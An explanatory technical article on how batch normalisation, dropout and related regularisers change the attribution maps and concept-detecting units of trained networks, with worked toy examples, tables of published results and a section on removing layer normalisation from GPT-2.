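# How batch normalisation, mixup, adversarial training and spectral normalisation change the interpretability of trained networks

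## Regularisers, explanations and how explanations are scored

A neural network is a function that passes its input through layers of simple units. Its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, determine what each unit computes. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. A regulariser is any change to the loss, the training data or the layers that makes the network generalise better to new inputs or withstand disturbed ones. Different regularisers also lead to different weights, so two networks can be equally accurate yet yield different explanations of what they do.

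Batch normalisation rescales the activations (output values) of each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) using their mean and spread over the current batch of training examples. Its inventors developed it partly to speed up training, but it also improves generalisation, and *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) lists it among the "effective training regularizers". Input noise adds random disturbances to the training examples. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels, and manifold mixup averages the activations of a randomly chosen layer rather than only the input. Adversarial training uses inputs altered, within a fixed size limit, to raise the loss as much as possible. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A spectral-norm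 penalty instead adds the squared norms to the loss.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives every input feature (a pixel, say, or a letter of DNA) a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The simplest version is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a case where the answer is obvious. If the score for a class is linear, S(x) = w·x + b, then the size of each weight is the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

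M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the class score's gradient at each pixel, kept the largest across the colour channels, and called the resulting plot a saliency map. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. A large value means that the class score is sensitive to small changes in that pixel, which doesn't necessarily mean that the pixel produced the score.

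The difference matters wherever the function flattens out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the saliency map gives no credit to the only input there is. Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline b that stands for the absence of any signal (for images, usually a black one) and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from b to x:

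IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ] dα

For the flattened function with b = 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

Input gradients and integrated gradients depend only on the function the network computes, not on how its layers implement it. So if a regulariser changes either map, it has changed the function somewhere, though possibly in a region where no data lie.

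Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, were after a different problem, the speckle in saliency maps of photographs. They suspected that the derivatives jump about over distances too small for a person to notice. To check, they followed the derivatives at one pixel along a short path between two images that look identical, with the network classifying every image on the path correctly, and the derivatives swung widely. Their method averages the maps of n noisy copies of the input:

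M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

When SmoothGrad was applied to Inception v3, an image classifier, noise of 10–20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies changed little. SmoothGrad works on a trained network and doesn't change its weights, unlike input noise used as a regulariser. Smilkov and colleagues found that combining the two produced the most coherent maps. However, some noisy copies fall outside the range of valid pixel values, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these copies, in a proportion as high as 12.6%, as another source of noise.

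Multiplying by the input also affects what a map can show. Integrated gradients multiply by the input minus the baseline, and several other methods multiply the plain gradient by the input. This makes sense in a linear model, because wᵢxᵢ is what feature i adds to the score. But a feature whose value is 0 receives an attribution of 0, however steeply the function rises there. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is 0, such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

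### What single hidden units respond to

The other kind of explanation names the concept that a unit inside the network responds to, such as lamps or bicycle wheels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) turned this into a measurement for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. They combined several image collections with human labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours into one dataset, Broden. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, marked the regions above that level, and compared those regions with the ones people had labelled for each concept. The score is intersection over union, the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one, with both areas summed over the images. A unit that scores above 0.04 for a concept counts as a detector for it, and a layer's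 interpretability is the number of distinct concepts it has detectors for.

That threshold is low, though Bau and colleagues report that networks rank the same at other thresholds. The dataset is a more serious limit, because a unit that responds to something outside Broden's vocabulary scores badly however cleanly it responds. Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the fifth convolutional layer, compared with 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

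Other scores for unit descriptions may be worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies simple sanity checks to the common ones and finds that many do not change even after massive changes to the concept labels, so those scores can't be measuring how well a unit matches a concept.

Bau and colleagues also applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, which leaves the network's output the same for every input. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, but input gradients would be identical because the function is identical. A regulariser could therefore scramble the units without changing the input-gradient maps, so anyone reporting "better interpretability" has to say which of the two they measured.

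### Scores for attribution maps

*Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient-based methods, found no consensus on how to evaluate these maps (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021). The scores in use measure quite different things.

One way to score an explanation is to compare it with a known correct answer. Natural data rarely come with one, so researchers create artificial data that do. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022), in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, used artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters with planted motifs, which are short patterns that proteins can bind to. Sequences in the positive class contained at least three motifs from a core set. Their attribution signal-to-noise ratio is the average attribution at the planted positions divided by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. They used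 the highest scores because biologists look for motifs among high-scoring positions. *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* also used synthetic DNA to test how regularisers alter saliency maps.

The planted motifs determine the label, but a network may well predict it correctly from some of them and ignore the rest. A map that correctly leaves out an ignored motif then gets a lower score.

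Other tests include inputs that are known not to matter. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* adds decoy genetic variants by shuffling real ones between people, which keeps their frequencies but breaks their link to the trait. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arrange images in a grid and cut the network's connections between them, so any attribution outside the relevant image is wrong. Their test cannot check attribution inside the relevant image. Boxes that people draw around objects are weaker evidence than either test, because networks also use context. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues show a butterfly photograph in which the leaf under the insect also receives attribution, which may be correct.

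**Sparsity.** The usual measure is the Gini index. In the form that Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, use, one sorts the absolute attributions φ of the d features from smallest to largest and computes

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (φ₍ₖ₎/‖φ‖₁) × (d − k + 0.5)/d

where ‖φ‖₁ is their sum. Equal attributions give 0, and a map with all its weight on one feature gives 1 − 1/d, which is close to 1 for an image. The index ignores which feature that is. A single wrong pixel scores as well as a single right one.

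**Stability.** Bhusal and colleagues measure the input side by adding noise to an image, keeping only cases where the prediction survives, and computing the structural similarity of the two maps. For the output side they use relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's logits (its raw class scores) and takes the worst case over nearby inputs x′ with the same predicted class:

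ROS = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′))/φ(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, ε)

Here z stands for the logits, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and lower scores are better. The denominator affects comparisons between networks, because the same change in the map gives a worse score if training has made the logits barely change under disturbance. Stability alone is also easy to achieve, since a map that ignored the input would be perfectly stable. Nielsen and colleagues want maps to stay stable under small harmless disturbances and to change when a malicious disturbance flips the decision, which is a stricter requirement than either score captures.

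Removal tests measure faithfulness by deleting the features that a map ranks highest. If the network uses those features, its prediction should worsen quickly. Bhusal and colleagues delete pixels in order of attribution and average the resulting drops in output. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to such tests in 2017 because an image with missing pixels is unlike the training images, so the output may fall for that reason alone. They concluded that no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of the damaged image, a faulty network and a faulty attribution method. Bhusal and colleagues use a test called ROAD, which fills the gaps with noisy estimates to keep the images closer to ordinary ones. This reduces the problem, but the result still depends on what fills the gaps. The test also uses only the order of the features, not the sizes of their scores.

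**Human ratings.** Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students with computer vision experience 60 pairs each of an image and its map. The maps came from networks trained in three different ways, and the students weren't told which was which. They rated on a five-point scale whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification. This is the right way to find out what people find legible, but it can't test faithfulness, because the students had no independent knowledge of what the network was using.

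A clean-looking map need not be faithful. Multiplying a gradient by the image sharpens the map, but Smilkov and colleagues note that an edge in the photograph can then appear in the map even when the gradient has none. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps in their comparison but was also prone to failure, especially on uniform backgrounds. A noisy map, in turn, may be faithful. Smilkov and colleagues say its scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision. If so, a regulariser that yields tidier maps has either changed the decision process or made the explanation worse by hiding those pixels.

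### A two-input example

One of these failures occurs in a linear model, f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2, trained on two examples, (1, 0) with label 1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. Training uses gradient descent on squared error and starts from the weights (0.1, 0.5).

The mean squared error over the two examples is (w1 − 1)². Its slope with respect to w1 is 2(w1 − 1), so at a learning rate of 0.1 each step moves w1 a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, and after 20 steps w1 is 0.99. The slope with respect to w2 contains the factor x2, which is 0 in both examples, so w2 stays at its initial value of 0.5.

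The fit is perfect in the limit and stays perfect on any test set in which x2 is always 0. The input gradient is (1, 0.5), so one third of the attribution (0.5 out of 1.5) falls on an input that never varied. That share depends on the initial value of w2, not on the data. It would have been two thirds if w2 had started at 2, and zero if w2 had started at 0.

The gradient map describes the function exactly, since the output rises by 0.5 when x2 rises by 1. It is misleading as an explanation of why the model's output was 1 for the input (1, 0), because w2·x2 contributed 0. SmoothGrad doesn't help, since the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere and averaging returns (1, 0.5) again. Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) give the sensible attribution (1, 0), but only because that baseline also has x2 = 0. From the baseline (0, 1), x2 receives −0.5.

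Not all the scores reveal the problem either. For the input (1, 0), the table compares the gradient map with two others, one that credits only x1 and one that gets the credit backwards. All three maps are the same for every input. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Map | Gini index | Change under input noise | Drop in output after removing the top feature | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
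| (1, 0.5), the trained model's gradient | 0.17 | none | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0), credit to x1 only | 0.5 | none | 1 | unbounded |
| (0, 1), credit to x2 only | 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 |

Stability scores don't distinguish the three maps. The backwards map scores better than the gradient on sparsity, and the gradient scores as well as the correct map on the removal test. Only the comparison with a known answer ranks all three correctly.

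The same thing happens in networks of practical size. In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) start from the standard encoding of DNA, which turns each letter into a single 1 and three 0s. These four numbers always sum to 1, so the training data don't vary along the direction in input space that raises all four together. The network's slope along this off-data direction is arbitrary, and test accuracy can't expose it because test sequences are encoded the same way. In the maps they examined, the gradient at about 5–15% of positions pointed more than 60 degrees away from the plane of valid inputs. Larger random initial weights made the problem worse, just as a larger initial w2 would in the toy. Integrated gradients gave less protection than in the toy, because every real letter differs from an all-zeros baseline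 partly in the off-data direction.

Their remedy subtracts the mean of the four gradients at each position, which in the two-input model would amount to deleting the second entry of the map. The subtraction brought the maps closer to the planted motifs without changing the network. A regulariser acts earlier, during training, and may or may not affect the weight itself.

The toy model isolates that one route. It shows exactly where w2 ends up under each regulariser if w2 starts at 0.5 and the data never affect it. It has no hidden units, so it can't show what units respond to. Its gradient is constant, so it can't show speckle or instability. Only one input is informative, so there is no second useful feature for a regulariser to make the model prefer.

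## Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation adds layers that stay in the network after training. These layers can change an explanation both by changing the weights the network learns and by affecting the method that computes the explanation. Input gradients are affected only through the weights, while some other attribution methods can be affected in both ways.

### The computation in training and afterwards

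The method comes from Ioffe and Szegedy's *Batch Normalization* (2015). Take one hidden unit, and let u₁ to uₘ be its values on the m examples of a batch, before the nonlinearity. The layer computes their mean and variance, standardises each value, and applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learns along with its weights:

μ = (1/m) Σ uᵢ  and  σ² = (1/m) Σ (uᵢ − μ)²

ûᵢ = (uᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε)  and  yᵢ = γûᵢ + β

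The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the original values were the best ones, the network could recover them by learning γ = σ and β = μ. In a convolutional layer, the mean and variance are computed over image positions as well as examples, and each filter has one γ and one β.

Ioffe and Szegedy also considered whitening, which gives every unit a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and removes the correlations between units. They instead standardised each unit separately, because whitening takes a lot of computation and is not differentiable everywhere. The difference matters for one explanation of what batch normalisation does to hidden units.

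During training, a unit's output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the finished network's output to depend on its input alone, so after training they replace μ and σ² with fixed values E and V, estimated from many training batches. Writing s for γ/√(V + ε), the layer then computes

y = s·u + (β − s·E)

Everything here except u is a constant, so the layer is a fixed scaling and shift. If the layer before it computes u = w·x + b, the two together compute

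y = (s·w)·x + s·(b − E) + β

which is a single linear layer with new weights and a new bias. Suppose a unit computes u = 4x, its training mean is 4, its standard deviation is 2, and γ and β are 1 and 0. Then y = (4x − 4)/2 = 2x − 2, and a unit with weight 2 and bias −2 can replace the pair.

Folding does not change the function, so it does not change input gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. In the example, the chain rule gives a slope of 4 × ½ = 2 before folding, and the folded unit has the same slope.

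All this assumes the network uses the fixed values E and V. If someone forgets to turn off training mode, the map depends on the rest of the batch. In a batch of two examples, standardising turns the larger value of u into 1 and the smaller into −1 (ignoring ε), whatever the original values are. A small change to either input therefore leaves both standardised values the same, and the gradient is zero everywhere.

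Theory is of little help in predicting which function a network trained with batch normalisation will learn. Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier with 14 times fewer training steps, and they attributed the gain to steadier inputs to each layer. But Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, still described the mechanics behind its benefits as an active area of research with competing perspectives. Its effects on explanations therefore mostly have to be measured.

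### Relevance propagation and canonization

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an attribution method that does depend on how the layers are written. It starts with the output score and passes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. At each step a unit k shares out its relevance Rₖ among the units j that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ

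Here a is a unit's activation and w is the weight of a connection. The sum in the denominator includes the bias as one more contributor. Variants of the rule give extra weight to positive contributions.

The original rules did not cover batch normalisation, and some researchers passed relevance through the layer unchanged. A small network with two hidden units illustrates the effect. Unit A is the one from the folding example, with u = 4x₁, a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so it outputs 2x₁ − 2. Unit B has u = 2x₂, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it outputs 2x₂. The network applies a ReLU to each unit's output and adds the results. For the input (2, 1), both units output 2 and the network outputs 4.

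With the bypass, A and B each receive a relevance of 2. Before normalisation, each has one input and no bias, so each passes all its relevance to that input, and the map is (2, 2). After folding, A's output of 2 consists of 4 from x₁ and −2 from the new bias. So x₁ receives 4, the bias absorbs −2, and the map is (4, 2). The input gradient is (2, 2) in both versions. Folding therefore raises x₁'s share of the map from a half to two thirds, although the network still computes the same function.

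The folded map equals the gradient multiplied by the input. The bypass map equals the integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0), because A is inactive until x₁ exceeds 1. Folding makes the map independent of whether the normaliser is implemented as a separate layer. This consistency is useful when comparing networks, but it doesn't establish that the folded map is more correct.

In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) call this kind of rewriting canonization, which means replacing a network with one that computes the same function without the problematic layers. They credit the idea of fusing batch normalisation into neighbouring layers to Hui and Binder's *BatchNorm Decomposition for Deep Neural Network Interpretation* (2019) and Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues' *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability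 of Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

Guillemot and colleagues tested folding on two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10. On MNIST, folding made little difference to a convolutional network's maps, apart from reducing stray relevance inside the loops of a 0 or a 9. On CIFAR-10, where their network reached 93.8% accuracy, the folded version separated objects from the background more clearly in every example, especially when the background was cluttered. They judged the maps by eye, according to whether each one marked what a person would look at. The results therefore concern how readable the maps are, and Guillemot and colleagues called for a proper measure.

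Pahde and colleagues supplied several methods for folding batch normalisation into a neighbouring linear layer, including one for DenseNet, an architecture in which each block receives the outputs of all earlier ones. DenseNet applies batch normalisation, then a ReLU, then a convolution, so the normaliser has no linear layer next to it. Their method swaps the normaliser and the ReLU. Normalising and then cutting off at zero gives the same result as cutting off at the value that the normaliser would map to zero and then normalising. After the swap, the normaliser is next to the convolution and can be folded into it.

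They then compared maps before and after folding for four pretrained image classifiers, using 50 ImageNet classes. The table gives their results for one common set of LRP rules. Faithfulness is the average drop in output as the highest-ranked regions are blurred. Localisation is the share of relevance inside a box around the object. Sensitivity is the average change in the map under small input changes, and lower is better.

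| Network | Faithfulness, before → after | Localisation, before → after | Sensitivity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 |

Localisation improved for all four networks, faithfulness for three, and stability only for DenseNet. Results differed under other rules, and with one of them faithfulness on EfficientNet fell from 0.29 to 0.20. DenseNet's maps also became slightly less sparse after folding, so ranking them by sparsity would have favoured the worse, unfolded maps. Pahde and colleagues explain that the unfolded maps concentrated on small groups of pixels that, judging by their low faithfulness scores, did not reflect what the network was doing.

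A further test used artificial scenes that come with questions and with masks of the objects needed to answer them. For the complex questions, folding raised the proportion of LRP's top-ranked pixels that fell inside the mask from 0.54 to 0.63. For a related method, excitation backpropagation, the proportion fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Overall, the evidence favours folding, but the benefit depends on the rule and the network.

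This matters more when comparing regularisers, because an LRP map of an unfolded batch-normalised network reflects both what training did and how the layers were implemented. Guillemot and colleagues avoided this problem in one comparison. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST without batch normalisation (99.0% accuracy) and one with it (99.2%), and folded the second before computing its maps. The first network's maps assigned relevance to the whole stroke of the digit, while the second's assigned it only to the edges of the stroke. The two networks were nearly equally accurate but must have learned different functions.

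The difference between networks with and without batch normalisation was bigger when the networks were fully connected, meaning that every unit receives every pixel. The maps followed the digit without batch normalisation but highlighted the whole centre of the image with it, wherever the normaliser was placed and whether or not it was folded. Accuracy stayed between 97% and 98.5%. Guillemot and colleagues suspect that the cause is MNIST, where the digit is always in the same place. They compared single networks by eye, so their results show that a difference can arise but give little evidence of how often it does.

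### The two-input example with a normaliser

The linear model with one useless input shows one way training could produce such differences. The weights in u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ again start at (0.1, 0.5), and u now passes through a normaliser with γ = 1 and β = 0. The batch consists of both training examples, (1, 0) with label 1 and (−1, 0) with label −1.

The values of u are 0.1 and −0.1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so the normalised outputs are 1 and −1. These already match the labels. The loss is zero at the first step and no weight ever moves. With the same mean and standard deviation at inference, the folded model is

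f(x) = (0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂)/0.1 = x₁ + 5x₂

The input gradient is (1, 5), so the second input, which never varied, accounts for five sixths of the gradient map. Without batch normalisation, it accounted for one third.

The standard deviation reflects only variation in the data, all of which comes from x₁. In the plain model, training raised w₁ from 0.1 to 1 and left w₂ alone, which improved the ratio between them. In the normalised model, dividing by 0.1 raises w₁ instead, but it multiplies both weights by ten, so their ratio stays at the initial 5 to 1.

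The convenient starting value of γ isn't responsible. If γ starts at 0.5, training moves γ to 1, but w₁ still stays put, because multiplying w₁ by any positive number leaves the normalised values unchanged and so the loss has no slope in that direction. Weight decay doesn't help either. This regulariser shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, and in the plain model it would gradually remove w₂, since nothing in the data pushes back. With the normaliser, both weights shrink by the same fraction, the standard deviation shrinks with them, and the division restores the original slopes. (A spectral-norm penalty can run into the same cancellation.)

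Batch normalisation can also do better than no normalisation. If w₁ starts at 2, the folded model is x₁ + 0.25x₂, and only a fifth of the map falls on x₂. But networks usually start from small random weights, for which the normalised model does worse. The effect would also be weaker in a real layer. When several inputs carry information, the weights on them change relative to one another, and each gradient step can only lengthen the vector they form, so the useless inputs' share declines somewhat during training. The toy model therefore shows the direction of the effect for small initial weights, but not its size in practice.

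### Adversarial inputs

The large slope on x₂ also makes the normalised model easier to fool, even though both models have perfect test accuracy. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most δ. For the example (1, 0), the attacker can lower the plain model's output by 1.5δ and the normalised model's by 6δ. The output therefore changes sign once δ exceeds 2/3 in the plain model and 1/6 in the normalised one.

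*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) reports an effect in the same direction for real networks. On five standard datasets, batch normalisation lowered robustness to small adversarial changes and to noise by double-digit percentages. Replacing batch normalisation with weight decay was enough to remove the link between a network's vulnerability and the number of its inputs.

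The toy model suggests one way this could happen. If it has n useless inputs instead of one, each with an initial weight of 0.5, the normalised model fails once δ exceeds 1/(1 + 5n), so each added input makes it more fragile. Without a normaliser, weight decay drives all those slopes towards zero, and the number of inputs stops mattering. The toy model does not show whether off-data directions account for much of the vulnerability that Galloway and colleagues measured. They relate their results to a theoretical analysis in which batch normalisation causes exploding gradients.

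*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) agrees that batch normalisation reduces robustness but attributes this to the estimated means and variances. Adversarial images shift the distribution of a layer's activations, so statistics estimated from ordinary images no longer fit them. As evidence, the paper cites Xie and colleagues, who trained with separate batch-normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images and obtained leading results on many classification datasets. If this explanation is right, the remedy is a different normaliser, whereas Galloway and colleagues' account suggests that weight decay may be a better choice than normalising at all.

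The dispute bears on explanations only indirectly. Networks that are vulnerable to small input changes tend to have large input gradients, but people usually rescale a saliency map before viewing it, so doubling the gradient at every pixel leaves the picture unchanged. The map changes only if the gradient grows by a larger factor at some pixels than at others. This happens in the toy example, but robustness figures alone can't show whether it happens in a real network.

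### Detectors for concepts

The evidence on hidden units is more direct. Bau and colleagues used their count of concept detectors to compare several versions of AlexNet, all trained on Places205, a dataset of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. The versions were a baseline, three repeats of it trained from different random initial weights, one with batch normalisation at every convolutional layer, and one without dropout. The baseline's fully connected layers used dropout, a regulariser that switches off a random selection of units at each training step.

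| Version of AlexNet | Accuracy | Concept detectors compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats from new random weights | about 50.0% | similar number |
| No dropout | 49.2% | more for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalisation | 50.5% | far fewer |

The most accurate version had the least interpretable units. Bau and colleagues concluded that accuracy is not the only property of a representation worth measuring. The repeats all gave similar results, so differences in the initial weights are unlikely to explain the drop in interpretability, although there was only one batch-normalised network.

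The layer's arithmetic can't explain the loss of detectors either. Network Dissection sets each unit's threshold relative to that unit's own activations, so multiplying them by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the marked regions. Folding the normaliser into the weights therefore wouldn't bring the detectors back. Training with batch normalisation must have changed what the units respond to.

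Bau and colleagues suggest that the cause is rotation, as in their experiment with AlexNet's fifth layer, where more detectors disappeared as the rotation grew. In their account, batch normalisation "whitens" the activations and evens out their scales, which makes it easy for a network to rotate its representation during training. Nothing in the loss favours units that match human concepts, so the network may then lose such units.

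In a follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked that rotating a representation does not hinder learning. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet that scored 50.3% and retrained the layers above from scratch, once on the original representation and once on a randomly rotated copy. The retrained networks reached 51.9% and 51.7%, respectively. So a network does about equally well whether or not its units match concepts.

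That makes the rotation account possible without showing that batch normalisation causes any rotation. There is also a gap in the reasoning, because batch normalisation standardises each unit separately and leaves the correlations between units, so it doesn't whiten the activations. Rotating whitened activations leaves every unit's variance at 1, but rotating correlated ones can change the variances. For example, if two units always have the same value and each has variance 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives one unit with variance 2 and another that is always 0, and batch normalisation would treat these differently. The ReLU after each unit also favours some axes over others. A direct test would look for a rotation of the batch-normalised units that restores the missing detectors, and neither paper reports such a test.

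Networks with batch normalisation can still have interpretable units. In both papers ResNet, which uses batch normalisation throughout, had more distinct detectors than any other architecture, and AlexNet had the fewest. Part of this difference is due to size, since Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting distinct detectors may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units in the layer, VGG ranked first. Still, the choice of architecture can easily outweigh any loss of interpretability from batch normalisation.

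### Class selectivity and the effect of dropout

A different measure points the same way. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked how strongly each unit prefers one class of image over the others. For each unit they computed its mean activation on every class and then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the mean for the class that activates the unit most and μ_rest is the mean over all other classes. A unit that is active for one class only scores 1, and a unit that is equally active for all of them scores 0. If the means are 3 and 1, selectivity is 0.5.

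Morcos and colleagues trained 11-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, four with batch normalisation and four without. Many units were highly selective in the networks without batch normalisation, and selectivity was substantially lower in the networks with it. They measured selectivity with an index that divides the difference between a unit's mean activation for its preferred class and its mean for the other classes by the sum of the two means. This index depends on where zero lies. A unit with means of 3 and 1 has an index of 0.5. Adding 2 to all its activations changes the means to 5 and 3 and lowers the index to 0.25, although the unit separates the classes as well as before and the next layer could cancel the shift with its bias. Batch normalisation includes a learned shift, which could account for some of the drop in selectivity. But batch normalisation also raised the mutual information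 between units and classes, which measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. A shift in activations could not have caused that increase, so each unit had come to carry information about more classes.

When Morcos and colleagues silenced more and more units, accuracy also stayed high for longer in the networks with batch normalisation than in those without it, as one would expect if no single unit is indispensable.

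They also questioned whether selective units matter. Silencing a highly selective unit did no more harm than silencing any other, and in the CIFAR-10 networks selectivity and importance were negatively correlated (−0.43), mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that studying selective units might mislead researchers about how a network works.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, by some of the researchers behind Network Dissection, is a reply to this. It confirms that removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy but shows that accuracy on particular classes can fall much further. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered an AlexNet's accuracy over 365 kinds of scene from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. More than half the units in the fifth layer caused a drop of over 10% in at least one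 class when removed, and more selective units tended to cause larger drops. So selective units are informative about particular classes, and the two papers' results are consistent when average accuracy is separated from accuracy on individual classes.

The reply also repeats the comparison with batch normalisation, using this worst-hit class as the measure. A batch-normalised AlexNet with similar accuracy showed smaller worst-case drops in all the convolutional layers. Batch normalisation therefore leaves single units less specialised on three measures (concept detectors, selectivity and the effect of removing a unit) from two groups of researchers. I would not extend this to newer architectures without further tests, since the networks tested are AlexNets and one small CIFAR-10 design.

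Dropout's effect on interpretability depends on which layers use it. In Bau and colleagues' comparison, networks with dropout in the fully connected layers had more object detectors. The ablation study applied dropout to the fifth convolutional layer, switching off half the filters at each step. Accuracy fell by 2%, the number of interpretable units in that layer dropped sharply, and no unit was still crucial to any class. The fourth layer partly compensated, as its units became more important to single classes.

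Morcos and colleagues suggest that dropout scatters information this way because a network can withstand missing units if what one unit carries is copied into several others. The network needs only enough copies to withstand the loss of the fraction of units that dropout removes. They tested this on small networks that had memorised random labels for MNIST digits. Accuracy held while they silenced units up to the dropout fraction used in training, and collapsed soon beyond that fraction.

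How much batch normalisation reduces interpretability depends on the method used to measure it. Network Dissection examines one unit at a time, and Zhou and colleagues list among its biases that it misses concepts that a group of units represents jointly. A batch-normalised network may contain the same concepts as one trained without batch normalisation, but spread over more units.

### Layer normalisation in language models

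Language models generally use layer normalisation instead, which doesn't need a batch. It takes the mean and standard deviation over all the units of a layer for one input, rather than over many inputs for one unit, so each input has its own divisor. If the activations are (3, 1), their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, which gives (1, −1). Doubling them to (6, 2) gives (1, −1) again. A fixed scaling and shift can give every input and its double the same output only if that output is the same for all inputs, so layer normalisation can't be folded into the neighbouring layers.

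This problem arose for attribution methods before it arose for language models. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) extended LRP to an older kind of normalisation in image classifiers, because the existing rules did not cover a layer that multiplies activations by a factor that depends on other activations.

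In a language model, the difficulty arises in the residual stream, a running sum to which each part of the network adds its output. Researchers want to measure how much each part contributed to the predicted word's score, but normalisation divides the stream by its standard deviation, which depends on every part's output. Suppose one part adds 2 in the direction that favours the word, and the stream's standard deviation is 2. After normalisation, its contribution is 1. If another part then doubles the standard deviation, the first part's contribution falls to 0.5, although its output is the same.

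Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, eliminated the problem by gradually removing the normalisation layers from the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, while training it further. This training used 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), a fraction of the original training data. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did the same for every size of GPT-2. For the largest, GPT-2 XL, the loss on held-out text rose by 0.03, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 3%. The amount of retraining data grew more slowly than the number of parameters, so the method may be practical for larger models.

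Removing normalisation most clearly helps direct logit attribution, which credits each part of the network with what it adds to a word's score. Without the final normalisation, the score is a linear function of the residual stream, so the direct contributions add up exactly and no longer depend on one another's size. Methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of changing an internal activation have less to gain, because the attention layers and other nonlinearities remain.

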